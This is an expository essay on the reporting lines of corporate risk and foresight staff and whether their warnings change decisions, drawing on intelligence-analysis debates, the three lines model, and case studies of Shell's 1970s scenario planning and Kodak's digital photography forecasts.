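# Where Risk and Foresight Staff Report, and Whether Their Warnings Change Decisions

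## Reporting lines, and how to tell whether a warning was heeded

Many large companies employ people to anticipate trouble. Some have scenario planners, who write detailed accounts of possible futures and test the company's plans against them. Banks and insurers have chief risk officers, executives who oversee risk. Manufacturers employ market forecasters, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have safety teams. Each of these people reports to a boss who usually has other goals as well, such as meeting a launch date, reaching a sales target or cutting the budget.

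A reporting line is the chain of managers who set a person's work, pay and promotion, and who hear that person's findings first. A company can redraw its reporting lines quickly, but finding out whether the new lines change any decisions is much harder. People have argued about this for decades in banking, spaceflight and intelligence work.

### Where the staff sit

Calder, an invented company, makes infusion pumps for hospitals, and its newest pump goes on sale in March. Dana, an engineer who assesses product risks, suspects that the battery overheats when nurses leave the pump charging overnight.

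Suppose first that Dana works in an embedded unit, where risk staff sit inside the team whose work they assess and report to its head. She then reports to the head of the pump project, whose bonus depends on the March launch. She also hears about the battery early, because she has lunch with the people who chose it.

In a central unit, she would work at headquarters on a team that serves the whole company and reports to a senior executive outside the pump business. She would see the pump at scheduled reviews, along with Calder's other products.

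A board-level line is a right and duty to report to the board of directors or one of its committees, as well as to management. Staff in either kind of unit can have one. It is often a dotted line, which is a weaker reporting line alongside the main one. For example, Calder's chief risk officer might answer to the chief executive from day to day and brief the board's risk committee four times a year. How useful this line is depends on things the organisation chart doesn't show, such as whether the committee ever meets the officer without the chief executive present.

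To hold back the pump, Dana would still need stop authority, the power to halt or delay a project without the consent of those who run it. Some organisations grant a milder version. *Managing Risks* (Kaplan and Mikes, 2012) describes one at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a NASA centre that builds spacecraft, where a review board of independent technical experts sets how much time and money each project must hold in reserve. A simple extension of an earlier mission might need 10 to 20 percent, and an entirely new component 50 to 75 percent. The board does not forbid projects, but the laboratory has deferred or cancelled projects that could not cover the reserve.

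### From noticing to acting

Sherman Kent, a historian who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, told trainees in 1971 that warning takes two parties. A warning is complete only when the person warned "hears, believes, and acts", according to the lecture notes Davis collected in *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations*. The sequence is longer in a company, where layers of managers separate the two parties. Someone notices the problem and states it, managers pass it up to someone with more authority (escalation), and someone who can change the plan believes it and then acts on it.

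A warning can fail at any step. Dana may never see the charging tests. She may write that "thermal margins merit further review" when she means that the pump could catch fire. The project head may hold her memo until April. The chief executive may read it and think Dana always writes this sort of thing, or may believe it and launch anyway.

The reporting line bears most directly on the early steps. It affects what Dana gets to see, how frankly she writes about the project of the person who sets her pay, and how many managers handle the memo on its way up. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Four managers stand between Dana and the chief executive, and each passes on 80 percent of the warnings that reach them. The share that arrives is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41 percent, though no single manager is suppressing much. With one manager in between, 80 percent arrive. (The sum assumes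 that managers drop warnings at random. If they drop the silly ones, the 41 percent may be the ones worth having. If they drop the unwelcome ones, the loss is worse than it looks.)

A reporting line that gets a warning to senior officials does not ensure that they believe it. Kent thought that analysts warn too often because they fear missing something important, that officials know this, and that each false alarm makes officials trust them less. Reporting to someone more senior does not solve this problem, and may even erode that trust faster. His best example is from September 1962, when the US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would probably not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Only John McCone, the director of central intelligence, doubted this. He was away when the agencies agreed the estimate, but Kent believed that even with direct access to the president he would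 have failed, because he had only an intuition and the president's leading experts on the Soviet Union disagreed with him. Kent's own office produced the national estimates, so he was not a neutral judge of why this one stood. Still, it is hard to see how a better reporting line could have helped McCone.

Whether anyone acts on a warning depends on who has stop authority and how much the response requires. Kent remarked that warning is much easier than preparing, and estimated that even a minor crisis in a small country might have 100 officials writing and clearing contingency plans.

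The test of whether a warning was heeded is uptake, meaning that a plan, budget, launch or limit differs from what it would otherwise have been. Kent set a lower bar. He was satisfied if officials took a warning seriously enough to call their colleagues together. A meeting about Dana's battery would meet his standard, but it counts as uptake only if Calder then moves the launch, changes the battery or does something else Calder would not otherwise have done. Uptake doesn't measure whether a decision was wise, because an executive can weigh a sound warning against other aims and be right to go ahead.

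### Distance and closeness

Some argue for keeping staff separate from the projects they assess, so that they can speak against a project without speaking against their own boss. Others argue that staff should work close to the project because they then know the work, and people consult them while the plan can still change. American intelligence officers have debated this, in nearly these terms, since the 1940s.

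Kent came to this subject with a grievance. During the Second World War he had helped run a central research branch, which moved to the State Department in 1945 with some 1,500 people. The department then turned this central unit into embedded ones by dividing the researchers among its regional bureaus, under the officials who ran policy. Kent resigned in 1946 and wrote *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*, published in 1949.

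The book is less one-sided than that history suggests. Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* recounts that Kent saw more danger in analysts sitting too far from policymakers than too close, since intelligence that officials ignore is useless. But he thought putting analysts under the officials they served might be "too heroic a cure". He thought good administration could deal with some of the harm, such as bosses using analysts as spare operational staff or keeping them busy with trivial questions, but could not stop analysts from bending their findings towards what the boss hoped or feared. So Kent wanted analysts to be managed separately, with a constant effort to make each side familiar with the other.

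Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who reviewed the book that year, wanted analysts to work much closer to the decisions. He thought they should show political leaders which parts of a situation the United States could influence, and stop treating the future as a tape already printed inside a machine. Kent came to favor more distance, and by the 1960s he was warning a colleague that analysts who spent time with policymakers would come to "serve power rather than truth".

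In *What To Do When Traditional Models Fail*, Medina (2002), a CIA officer writing for colleagues, made a later and sharper case for closeness. Medina pointed out that officials no longer depended on analysts for news. In a survey of people who read one of the agency's senior bulletins, almost half volunteered that they often read the raw reports themselves. A detached analyst who summarised events was telling them what they already knew. Medina admitted that serving customers closely reduces neutrality somewhat, but argued that integrity is different. It means giving customers the full answer even when they will dislike it, and an analyst can do that while working closely with them. If forced to choose between detachment and impact, Medina would choose impact. In *Evolution Beats Revolution in Analysis*, Ward (2002) replied that Medina's proposals addressed no real problem and ignored changes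 the agency had already made.

Kent and Medina disagree about whether professional standards hold up when the person who dislikes the answer is also the boss. Medina's surveys show what officials read, but not that analysts who worked closer to those officials changed more decisions or stayed honest. The pressure is probably worse in a company than in an intelligence agency, because Dana is judging her own manager's pump, while an analyst of Soviet policy is judging a foreign government.

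A second illustration, again with invented numbers, shows why neither argument is decisive on its own. Embedded staff notice 80 percent of problems and report half of those, so they report 40 percent of all problems. Central staff notice 50 percent and report 90 percent of those, or 45 percent of the total. If the embedded staff reported 57 percent of what they noticed instead of half, they would overtake the central staff. A unit that noticed problems at the embedded staff's rate and reported them at the central staff's rate would report 72 percent.

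In 2007, risk managers at JP Morgan Private Bank sat beside the people making investments and reported both to the business and to an independent central risk function. One of them told Kaplan and Mikes that when a portfolio manager proposes three trades that all add the same type of risk, nine times out of ten the manager did not mean to, and the two of them redesign the trades. This is the kind of benefit that defenders of closeness expect. Kaplan and Mikes also saw a danger that embedded staff would "go native" and start making deals instead of questioning them.

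Elsewhere in the same bank, risk staff in the chief investment office had no such second line. They reported to Ina Drew, who ran the office, and not to the firm-wide risk function. Drew was also the main contact with senior management, so, according to INSEAD Knowledge, she was essentially the only person who could escalate a problem. The office's credit trades, known as the "London Whale" affair, had lost $6.2 billion by December 2012, according to the Yale Program on Financial Stability.

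This comparison is too flawed as a natural experiment to justify crediting the second reporting line. The two units traded different things, the evidence for the private bank is largely its own staff's description, and hardly anyone would have studied the investment office's reporting lines if the trades had made money.

### The three lines model

Most large companies use several placements at once. The usual pattern is the three lines model, which divides risk work among the people who run an activity, those who oversee its risks, and the auditors who check both. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, publishes the standard version. At Calder, the pump project would be the first line, responsible for making pumps and for managing its own risks. The central risk unit would be the second, which advises, monitors and challenges the project, and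 internal audit would be the third.

Only the auditors are really independent of management. In the IIA's model, they answer primarily to the board, which hires and fires the chief audit executive and meets that person without managers present. A chief risk officer may also have a direct line to the board, and in some regulated financial institutions the law requires one. But the IIA holds that second-line staff are never fully independent, whatever their reporting line, because their advice is part of how management decides. The drawback of the auditors' independence is that they would ask whether Calder tested its batteries and whether the results reached the right people, but someone like Dana would still have to notice that the battery is hot.

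The model spread after the financial crisis of 2007–08. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75 percent of those who knew the model reported that their organisation followed it. Yet Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, found no good study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence that internal audit alone does. For example, in a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinationals in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, though the sample was small and the result reflects only perceptions. Critics say that oversight staff are too close to the people pursuing profits, and that dividing responsibility among several people leaves nobody responsible. They add that second-line staff may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

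In 2022 Schuett found no sign that the AI research labs or the big technology companies had adopted the full model, although the technology companies did seem to have internal auditors. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, should have internal auditors, partly to give directors a more accurate picture of the risks. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, described developers who paid outsiders to test their models for dangerous capabilities, but found little evidence that anyone was checking the companies' governance.

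### Why cases mislead

Schuett says the evidence is missing partly because nobody can randomly assign companies to different organisation charts, a problem that applies wherever risk staff report. The available evidence is therefore case histories, mostly about disasters, and these case histories are misleading in fairly predictable ways.

If a Calder pump burns down a ward, investigators will find Dana's memo and read it as a clear warning. But in January it was one of forty memos, and a couple of the others may have included assurances that the battery was fine. The investigators are also unlikely to look up her earlier memos. If Dana had raised the alarm over five previous pumps and all five had worked, an executive could reasonably discount the sixth alarm. Warnings that were heeded are also hard to find in the record. If Calder had quietly replaced the battery, there would have been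 no fire and no inquiry, only a seemingly needless expense in the accounts.

Ten disasters at companies with embedded risk staff prove little unless someone also counts the companies with the same arrangement and no disaster. This limits even the best inquiries. After the financial crisis, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards took evidence on how banks had gone wrong. Its report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), found that boards of very different designs had failed, including some that came close to best practice on paper, and that risk and control staff often lacked the standing to do their jobs. The commission concluded that structural changes to boards would not have prevented the last crisis and would not prevent the next. The failure of boards that looked sound on paper is good evidence that a correct organisation chart is not enough. But a study of failures can't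 support the commission's broader conclusion, because it leaves out the banks where a well-placed risk officer may have talked the chief executive out of a risky decision.

The hardest problem is that companies inclined to heed warnings also tend to give their risk staff better positions. At Hydro One, a Canadian electricity company, the chief risk officer ran dozens of workshops a year in which employees voted anonymously on the worst risks, and the company steered investment towards reducing them. Kaplan and Mikes note that he had the chief executive's explicit backing, so it is unclear whether the risk office's position won it attention or a chief executive who was already paying attention gave it that position. The same reporting line under an indifferent chief executive might achieve nothing. Statistical comparisons of many banks can avoid the bias of hand-picked cases, but they still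 face this problem. The ideal test would be a company that moved its risk staff and changed nothing else, but companies mostly reorganise after a disaster, when everyone is more careful anyway.

Five questions help to keep these problems in view when reading any particular case:

- Who gave the warning, and how plainly?
- To whom did that person report at the time?
- Who had the power to stop the plan?
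- What changed afterwards that would not have changed anyway?
- What else could explain the outcome? Staff may have feared a manager whatever the chart looked like, bonuses may have rewarded speed, a written threshold may have forced the decision, or a regulator may have been pressing from outside.

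## Shell: a central planning team with access to the top managers

In the early 1970s the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell had a central unit, Group Planning, that could warn the company's top managers directly. Its planners argued that the era of cheap, plentiful oil was about to end. In October 1973 Arab producers cut their output, and oil prices soon quadrupled. Pierre Wack, the planner who became famous for the warning, was more modest about how many of Shell's managers had acted on it in time than business writers, who have often told the story as a triumph of foresight.

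### Who sat where

A Committee of Managing Directors, rather than a chief executive, led Shell on behalf of two parent companies, one British and one Dutch, with headquarters in London and The Hague. The committee depended on consensus and sent its recommendations to the parents' boards for formal approval. Below it were some 300 companies, and Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) explain in *Living in the Futures* that the ones running Shell's business in each country had a great deal of autonomy. (Wilkinson had worked on Shell's scenario team and Kupers as a Shell executive, and they interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the planning work.) Planners who convinced the committee therefore still had to convince managers from Canada to Japan.

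In 1965 Jimmy Davidson, who ran economics and planning for Shell's exploration and production division, asked Ted Newland, a company veteran, to start Long-Term Studies at the London headquarters. Newland remembered being given a cubicle on the 18th floor and told to think about the future. Davidson became Shell's first overall head of planning in 1967. In 1971 he brought Wack, who had been head of planning at the French company, Shell Française, to London to win the attention of the most senior executives. Wack led Group Planning's business environment division for the next ten years.

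The planners could brief the committee, and later the managers below it and the national companies, but they had no authority to stop a project. If a national company wanted to build a refinery, the planners could only argue against it.

### A warning that reached the top and changed nothing

Shell's official view of the future came from a computer-driven system, the Unified Planning Machinery, whose six-year forecasts assumed that existing trends would continue. Newland's study of the year 2000 contradicted this view. According to Turnbull's *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (2022), a history based on Wack's papers and British government archives, Newland calculated that by 2000 the world would need another 110 million barrels of oil a day. He doubted that the industry could supply them without causing political conflict.

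Shell then asked a dozen of its largest operating companies and business sectors to look fifteen years ahead. Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* that they came to much the same conclusion: spare capacity was disappearing, the world would rely on the Persian Gulf for extra oil, and the Gulf states would have good reasons not to pump it.

By mid-1971 Newland and a colleague, Henk Alkema, had sent the first oil-price scenarios to senior executives, and in June Wack presented a set in person. In one scenario nothing surprising happened, and in another, oil-producing governments tripled their tax on each barrel in 1975, when their price agreement with the companies came up for renegotiation. A third assumed slow economic growth, and a fourth a shift to coal and nuclear power. The executives did nothing with the scenarios, and Wack sums up the usual reaction to such work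 as "So what! What do I do with scenarios?"

Wack thought his audience was used to uncertainty, since they routinely decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploratory drilling. For those decisions, they could use geological theory and similar rock formations elsewhere to judge the odds. The first scenarios gave them several possible futures but no way to judge among them.

No middle manager had softened or delayed this warning. It arrived intact, in front of the right people, and failed anyway.

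### September 1972

The planners started again by asking what each oil-exporting country would want. Iran's reserves would grow for about five years and then shrink, so at some point Iran would do better to raise its price than its output. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, and oil left in the ground might hold its value better than money in a bank. When the planners sorted the exporters by their reserves and their capacity to spend the income, they found no country with plenty of both, so no exporter had a strong motive to produce all the oil that Shell's plans required.

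Wack and Newland also worked on how they presented their ideas. Turnbull describes a retreat at a monastery in Lurs, France, where they decided to frustrate the senior executives for four or five days until the executives stopped resisting. Turnbull compares the technique to those used by cults.

In September 1972 Wack presented two families of scenarios to top management. In the A family, a disruption arrived around 1975, and the scenarios differed in whether private companies, governments or nobody dealt with it. The planners thought this family was much more likely. They based the B family on the optimism they expected from the managers. They assumed there would be enough oil, then worked out what else would have to be true.

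One of the B scenarios needed three miracles. The first was finding enough oil in every producing region, when Shell's own exploration staff put the chance at 30 percent for each region. (If there were only three regions and their outcomes were independent, the chance of success in all of them would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 3 percent.) The second was that every exporter would willingly run down its reserves to suit its customers. The third was that there would never be a war, an accident or an unexpected jump in demand, even though there would be no spare capacity to deal with one.

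Wack believed this attack on the executives' assumptions finally got their attention. They decided to use scenario planning in Shell's central offices and larger operating companies, and to quietly warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries.

The warnings to governments had begun earlier. Sir David Barran, chairman of the British parent company, had asked for a forecast of the industry's prospects in 1970, and in the autumn of 1971 he told the British prime minister, Edward Heath, that an energy crisis was coming. So one of the most powerful people at Shell was already acting on the planners' message about a year before the presentation that is supposed to have won over the top managers.

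The government was harder to persuade. The Treasury and the trade department expected oil prices to fall. In December 1973, during the embargo, Davidson briefed officials in Whitehall. He recalled that the head of the civil service slept through most of the talk.

### How many managers acted

After briefing the managing directors, the planners briefed the next level of management. The meetings were long, the managers were appreciative, and Wack thought he had won over a large share of them. But in the following months he found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios and preparing for a disruption.

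This figure is Wack's impression rather than a count. He doesn't explain what made something a decision centre, how many there were, or how he could tell that one was acting. The figure is more credible because he had little reason to understate his own results, although a disappointing first attempt sets up the part of his article in which better scenarios succeed. The estimate covers only the months after the 1972 briefings. Wack gives no figure for October 1973, by which time managers had seen another round of scenarios.

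In that round the planners dropped the B family and treated a sharp price rise as certain, with only its date and size in doubt. They told exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and refiners and marketers that their industry was about to become a low-growth one. For managers who still wanted to build, they added two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, which let managers estimate how much Shell would regret preparing too early.

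Wack says these scenarios worked because they addressed the managers' deepest concerns. He also says the events of October soon convinced any managers who still had doubts, so the effect of the scenarios is hard to separate from that of the embargo.

There is also some doubt about what managers had seen by then. Wack's account of the 1973 scenarios includes the best-known image from Shell's scenario work, a canoeist approaching "the rapids". But Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, dates the phrase to a planning document of October 1974 and credits it to another planner, Gareth Price. Turnbull reproduces a drawing of the branching river from a document of the same date. If Jefferson is right, the image reached managers a year too late to prepare them for the oil shock of October 1973.

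Jefferson became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, so he was not on the team for the earlier briefings, and he clearly feels that Wack got too much of the credit. His memory is also imperfect. He describes colleagues in the mid-1970s as mindful of *Our Common Future*, a United Nations report published in 1987. But his account of the scenarios cites dated internal documents, often by page, and these deserve more weight than anyone's recollections.

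### What Shell did differently

Wack names few decisions in his article. Besides the two that followed the September presentation, he describes Shell phasing out the Unified Planning Machinery and decentralising further, because it expected an oil shock to hit each country differently. He says this helped the national companies adjust faster. According to an introduction to the article, Shell sold its surplus oil before prices collapsed, while other companies were stockpiling after the Iran–Iraq war began.

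Shell (2013) makes a larger claim in a book marking forty years of scenarios, crediting the 1973 set with gains "running into the billions of dollars" from selling refineries and installations or choosing not to replace them. If Shell would otherwise have kept or rebuilt those refineries, the scenarios changed very large decisions. But any oil company had reason to cut its refining once demand weakened, so Shell might have done the same without them.

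In the clearest example of a changed decision, Shell acted on the planners' advice and lost money. Davidson later recalled that the work of Newland and his colleagues "resulted directly in the Group's investment in the fields of coal and nuclear". In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a design for a gas-cooled reactor. By 1981 Shell had concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably, and it sold its share back to Gulf. The planners were right that oil would become expensive, but one of the alternatives they favoured was a poor investment.

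Jefferson thinks the scenarios' main effect was to restrain investment. In about 1975, for instance, Shell's chemicals business was considering a major expansion because orders had picked up. Jefferson persuaded its planners that customers were only refilling their warehouses. This kind of success is probably more common than foreseeing an oil crisis.

Those who see a larger effect point to Shell's results. Kleiner's *The Man Who Saw the Future* (2003), an admiring article about Wack, says that Shell was financially one of the weaker oil majors in the late 1960s and became one of the industry's two leaders, partly because managers had begun to economise before the shock. Exxon became the other leader without Wack's help. Shell had also discovered the large Brent oil field in the North Sea in 1971, in partnership with Esso.

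### Access, persuasion and retelling

The planners' access to the committee can't explain why their second attempt went better than their first, because they had that access both in June 1971, when nothing happened, and in September 1972. Access may still have been necessary. Without it, the planners might not have had a second chance, and the committee could hardly have spread scenario planning to the operating companies.

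The redesigned scenarios are a more plausible explanation. They gave executives a chain of reasoning they could test, part of which came from Shell's own exploration staff. But the oil market had also changed. In February 1972 two members of Kuwait's parliament accused the Kuwait Oil Company of overstating the country's reserves, and the government later froze production. An executive who followed the news had better reasons to believe Wack in September 1972 than in June 1971, even if he had given the same talk both times.

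Wack was dissatisfied with the 1972 design and later thought that its six scenarios were far too many. In his second 1985 article, *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids*, he recalls telling a futurist who had also produced six that the result was "impenetrable".

Systematic interviews with managers have become a standard part of the Shell method, but they began after the 1973 oil embargo, too late to explain the method's early success. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, a history drawn from Wack's archive, finds that Group Planning began interviewing all of Shell's managers systematically in 1974. Wilkinson and Kupers put the start of extensive structured interviews after 1988. Wack admits that in 1973 he and his colleagues had only an intuitive sense of how closely a scenario must fit a manager's worries.

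In a study published in Bösch and Graf's *The Energy Crises of the 1970s* (2014), Nuno Luis Madureira names Wack, Newland and James Akins, a US State Department official, as the three people who came closest to anticipating the shock. All three saw that the exporters' interests and the tight market pointed towards a crisis, with or without a war. But they were wrong about the date by about two years, and much further off on the price.

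Sources differ on how wrong the planners were about the oil price. Madureira says Shell's planners expected about $5 a barrel by 1975. Jefferson reports that the most extreme scenario in the January 1973 planning document put the price at $6.15, and that a Shell paper two years earlier had not considered anything above $2.75 by 1975. Kleiner says the planners warned that oil could go to $10, which is well above the figure in the document and not far short of the $13 it reached.

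Akins independently reached a similar conclusion but found little support in his own department and less in the White House. Madureira concludes that Wack, by contrast, changed how Shell's management thought. However, Madureira's account of Shell draws heavily on articles by Wack and other former Shell planners.

Much of the evidence has this weakness. Wack published his articles three years after retiring, when he was advising other companies on scenarios. According to Andersson, he later founded a consultancy, Global Business Network, with two former Shell colleagues, Napier Collyns and Peter Schwartz, and it taught the method to large multinationals. Fosbrook's dissertation *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (2017) traces how the technique spread, and Turnbull reports that Fosbrook doubts whether Wack's scenarios affected Shell's operations at all. Turnbull accepts that Wack and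 his admirers inflated the legend, but argues that Wack's papers show real influence on the company. Those papers came to Oxford from Collyns, according to the Oxford Futures Library's page on the collection.

Andersson thinks the scenarios were meant to influence people outside the company as well as inside it, which the usual question overlooks. Shell feared that governments would respond to scarcity by regulating or nationalising the industry, and scenarios gave its executives a way to present multinational oil companies as the guardians of an orderly market. If Andersson is right, the early warnings to Heath were part of the scenarios' purpose rather than a by-product of good planning, and a study of refinery decisions would leave them out.

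Wilkinson and Kupers admire scenario planning, but they are nearly as sceptical as the historians about the story of Shell and the 1970s oil crises, which they call a "mythology". They found no solid examples of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies. They think scenarios about a particular project or country improved decisions directly, but global scenarios did so only indirectly.

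### After Wack

The embargo made the planners' reputation, but they did not listen well to warnings from within their own team. In March 1976 Jefferson had a hunch that the Shah of Iran would fall. Only one other member of the scenario team took it seriously. Jefferson says that Wack and Newland, both optimists, paid too little attention to the risk of another oil shock. The scenarios of June 1978 cautiously mentioned a possible coup in Saudi Arabia or Iran, and the Shah was gone by early 1979. Kleiner lists the price shock that followed among the events that scenario planning had alerted the managing directors to, but by Jefferson's account the warning had stalled much earlier, inside the planning team.

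Wack and Newland left in 1982. Earlier that year, Newland had recited "Humpty Dumpty" to the managing directors to argue that the exporters' cartel would fall apart, and the oil price collapsed a few years later. But Wilkinson and Kupers report that top management largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s. Some insiders blamed planners who didn't listen to executives, and others thought the work had moved too far from oil and from Shell. Andersson describes a rift with planners who now believed that dependence on cheap fossil fuels was over.

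Kees van der Heijden took over the scenario team in 1988 and began the structured interviews. His successor, Joseph Jaworski, spent six months on more than 100 of them, each lasting three or four hours. Wilkinson and Kupers judge that the interviews worked, because executives afterwards seldom dismissed a scenario as irrelevant, though they sometimes asked for rewrites. It is difficult to tell from outside whether a rewrite made a scenario more useful or less unpleasant.

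Shell has come close to closing the team at least three times. The team survived Shell's 2005 change to a single parent company under a chief executive, and its work moved closer to the energy business. Within days of the bank Lehman Brothers' collapse in 2008, it presented scenarios of recession and recovery to the executive committee, which suggests that its access to top managers was as good as ever.

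In the most recent account, *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025) write that Shell "ignored" its first scenarios because a small group of planners in London had not involved enough top leaders. This is hard to reconcile with Wack's account, in which the top leaders were persuaded first and most of the managers below them were not, unless involving leaders means more than briefing them. Senior leaders had more ownership of the later scenarios, which Schoemaker and Phadnis consider perhaps less brilliant but far more influential. They add that the practice lasted only once Shell had also trained its managers and redesigned its whole business planning system.

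## Kodak: a market forecast the chief executive had backed

In 1981 Vince Barabba, head of market intelligence at Eastman Kodak, studied whether digital photography could replace film, a world market that Kodak dominated. He had the chief executive's support before he began, whereas Shell's planners needed two attempts to win over their top managers. Barabba concluded that digital photography could replace film, and that Kodak had roughly ten years to prepare. Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012.

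Kodak spent billions of dollars on new businesses, including digital photography, and some of the people who know its history best doubt the common story that it ignored a correct forecast.

### The 1981 study

In August 1981 Sony demonstrated the Mavica, a prototype electronic camera that stored up to 50 pictures on a floppy disk and displayed them on a television. The study began around that time, when one of the largest retailers that developed Kodak film asked Barabba whether it should be worried, according to Mui's *How Kodak Failed* (2012). Barabba, who was new to Kodak, had run the US Census Bureau until that year, according to the bureau's short biography, *Vincent P. Barabba*.

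Barabba compared the two technologies and estimated how fast people would switch. Among other things, he looked at the cost of digital equipment, the quality of its images and prints, and whether cameras, displays and printers would work together. His findings suggested that few people would buy digital cameras at first, so film was safe for a while.

Walter Fallon was the chief executive in 1981. His support for the research is the best evidence that Barabba had access to the top of the company, though it is weaker than it seems. Barabba's title suggests a central unit, but Mui doesn't say whom he reported to or which executives received the finished study, only that Kodak's management had it. Fallon could also have supported the research without accepting its conclusion.

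Mui was also Barabba's colleague at a firm called the Devil's Advocate Group, and his article recommends Barabba's book on how executives should use market research. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022), another account of Kodak's story, draws on company records and interviews with 27 former Kodak decision-makers, who did not include Barabba.

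Mui calls the forecast remarkably accurate. Barabba was right about the direction and the slow start, but the change took longer than the ten years he forecast. In 1991, at the end of that period, Kodak launched a line of professional digital cameras that cost at least $20,000 each, and it had sold 974 by 1994. Worldwide sales of digital cameras first passed a million in 1999 and overtook sales of film cameras only in 2002. An executive who treated 1991 as a deadline would have been ready years before there was a mass market.

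Kodak's forecasters had been more accurate in 1978, when they expected digital photography to replace film in the 2000s, according to another draft of Vinokurova and Kapoor's paper. So Barabba's message was not new to Kodak.

### Sasson's camera

An even earlier warning came from the division that made Kodak's photographic equipment. In 1975 Steve Sasson, an electrical engineer in its research laboratory, completed the first portable digital camera. It used a type of light-sensitive chip that Bell Labs had developed. Its pictures had 10,000 pixels, while a frame of 35 mm film was comparable to about 10 million.

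In his 1976 technical report, Sasson was cautious about the camera itself but imagined a future small colour camera with removable memory, whose pictures people could send over ordinary communication lines. He and his manager, Gareth Lloyd, presented the invention to senior managers several times and obtained a patent. Kodak did not try to sell the camera. Managers doubted that customers wanted to look at photographs on a television, and thought the resolution was too low and the cost too high.

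The objections were reasonable in 1976. Sasson later described the reaction less charitably as "that's cute—but don't tell anyone about it". When Lloyd asked Douglass Harvey, the head of the division, whether Sasson should continue, Harvey replied, "Yes, and I hope you will fail."

This reply is poor evidence that Kodak's managers couldn't see the threat, since Harvey saw it well enough to hope the project would fail. He let the work go on anyway. The attitude was old at Kodak. In the 1950s C.E.K. Mees, founding director of its research laboratories, told staff working on photocopiers that he hated to see them doing it because it would help others displace film.

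Senior managers heard about Sasson's camera repeatedly, and Kodak kept paying for digital research, even though he worked in an embedded unit of a company that depended on film, where a warning about the end of film might easily have gone no further. Sasson showed managers that a camera without film was possible, and Barabba later gave them a rough date for the end of film, but as far as the surviving accounts show, neither gave them a way to make money from digital photography.

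### Why the chief executive's backing was not enough

Barabba's case suggests that a warning can fail even when someone powerful hears it. He had Fallon's support, was broadly right and had no digital project of his own to promote. Yet Mui thinks Kodak wasted its ten years by using digital technology to prop up film. His main example is Advantix, a film system launched in 1996 that cost Kodak more than $500 million to develop and launch. One of the cameras let people preview their shots digitally but still used film.

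The most obvious explanation is that film was so profitable. Kodak's managers feared that digital cameras would earn only the thin margins of consumer electronics, too little to support a company with costs based on the film business. George Fisher, who came from Motorola to be chief executive in 1993, told the *New York Times* that Kodak had regarded digital photography as "the enemy".

The distant date may also have encouraged delay. If Kodak discounted future money by 15 percent a year, a loss of $100 million ten years away would count for $100 million ÷ 1.15¹⁰, or about $25 million, in a decision today. These figures are invented, but companies routinely make such calculations. Fallon also handed over to Colby Chandler in 1983, so he would never have to answer for what happened in 1991.

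Barabba left soon afterwards, in 1985 according to Mui and 1986 according to the Census Bureau. In 1989 the board chose Kay Whitmore, who had risen through the film business, to succeed Chandler. Mui thinks the other candidate, Phil Samper, understood digital technology much better. Whitmore promised to stay closer to film and photographic chemicals, although he also launched a product that put film photographs on compact discs. The board fired him in 1993 and hired Fisher. By 2002, when digital cameras overtook film cameras, Kodak was on its fourth chief executive since Fallon, and one chief executive's backing for the forecast had not committed the others to it.

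Fallon does not seem to have been bound either, because nothing in Mui's account suggests that the study was tied to a decision. Barabba had identified the first megapixel camera as a point when digital photography would become viable, and in 1986 Kodak's laboratories built a sensor with 1.4 million pixels. If Fallon had agreed in advance that this milestone would release money for a consumer camera, Chandler would at least have had to spend the money or explain why not.

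It would have been a bad trigger, though. One of the first cameras to use the sensor had a 15-pound power supply and cost at least $11,500, while four-fifths of the film cameras in use had cost less than $50. A better trigger would have combined resolution with price. Even then, the factors Mui lists all concern when digital photography would be good enough to replace film, not how Kodak would make money afterwards.

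### Whether Kodak ignored the warning

Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, recalls in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that the company's leaders constantly tracked how fast digital photography was replacing film. They avoided discussing this in public because they feared that doing so would hasten film's decline, and critics mistook their silence for ignorance.

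Shih argues that Kodak had few good options even though it knew about the change. Colour film was hard to make. Kodak coated plastic moving at 300 feet a minute with as many as 24 layers of chemicals, in the dark, and only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert could compete seriously. A good engineer could buy the parts of a digital camera and put them together, so hundreds of companies could enter the business. Kodak also couldn't easily shrink its film factories. Smaller batches cost more per roll, and when Kodak discontinued a type of film, some of the photographers who used it switched to digital. Shih's division still won a leading share of the camera market, but smartphones soon destroyed most of that market.

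Shih is defending his own division, and he joined Kodak sixteen years after Barabba's study. Stephen Waybright, an engineer who worked at Kodak from 1983 to 1997, disputed Shih's account in a reader's comment. In 1990 Waybright was chief engineer of a system that made fantasy photographs at Epcot, a Disney theme park. The system included a printing hub in Ohio that could deliver prints the next day anywhere in the continental United States. Waybright thought Kodak could easily let people with home computers use the hub, then build a photo-sharing service around it. But he wrote that Kodak's strategy was to expand digital photography only where it wouldn't take sales from film.

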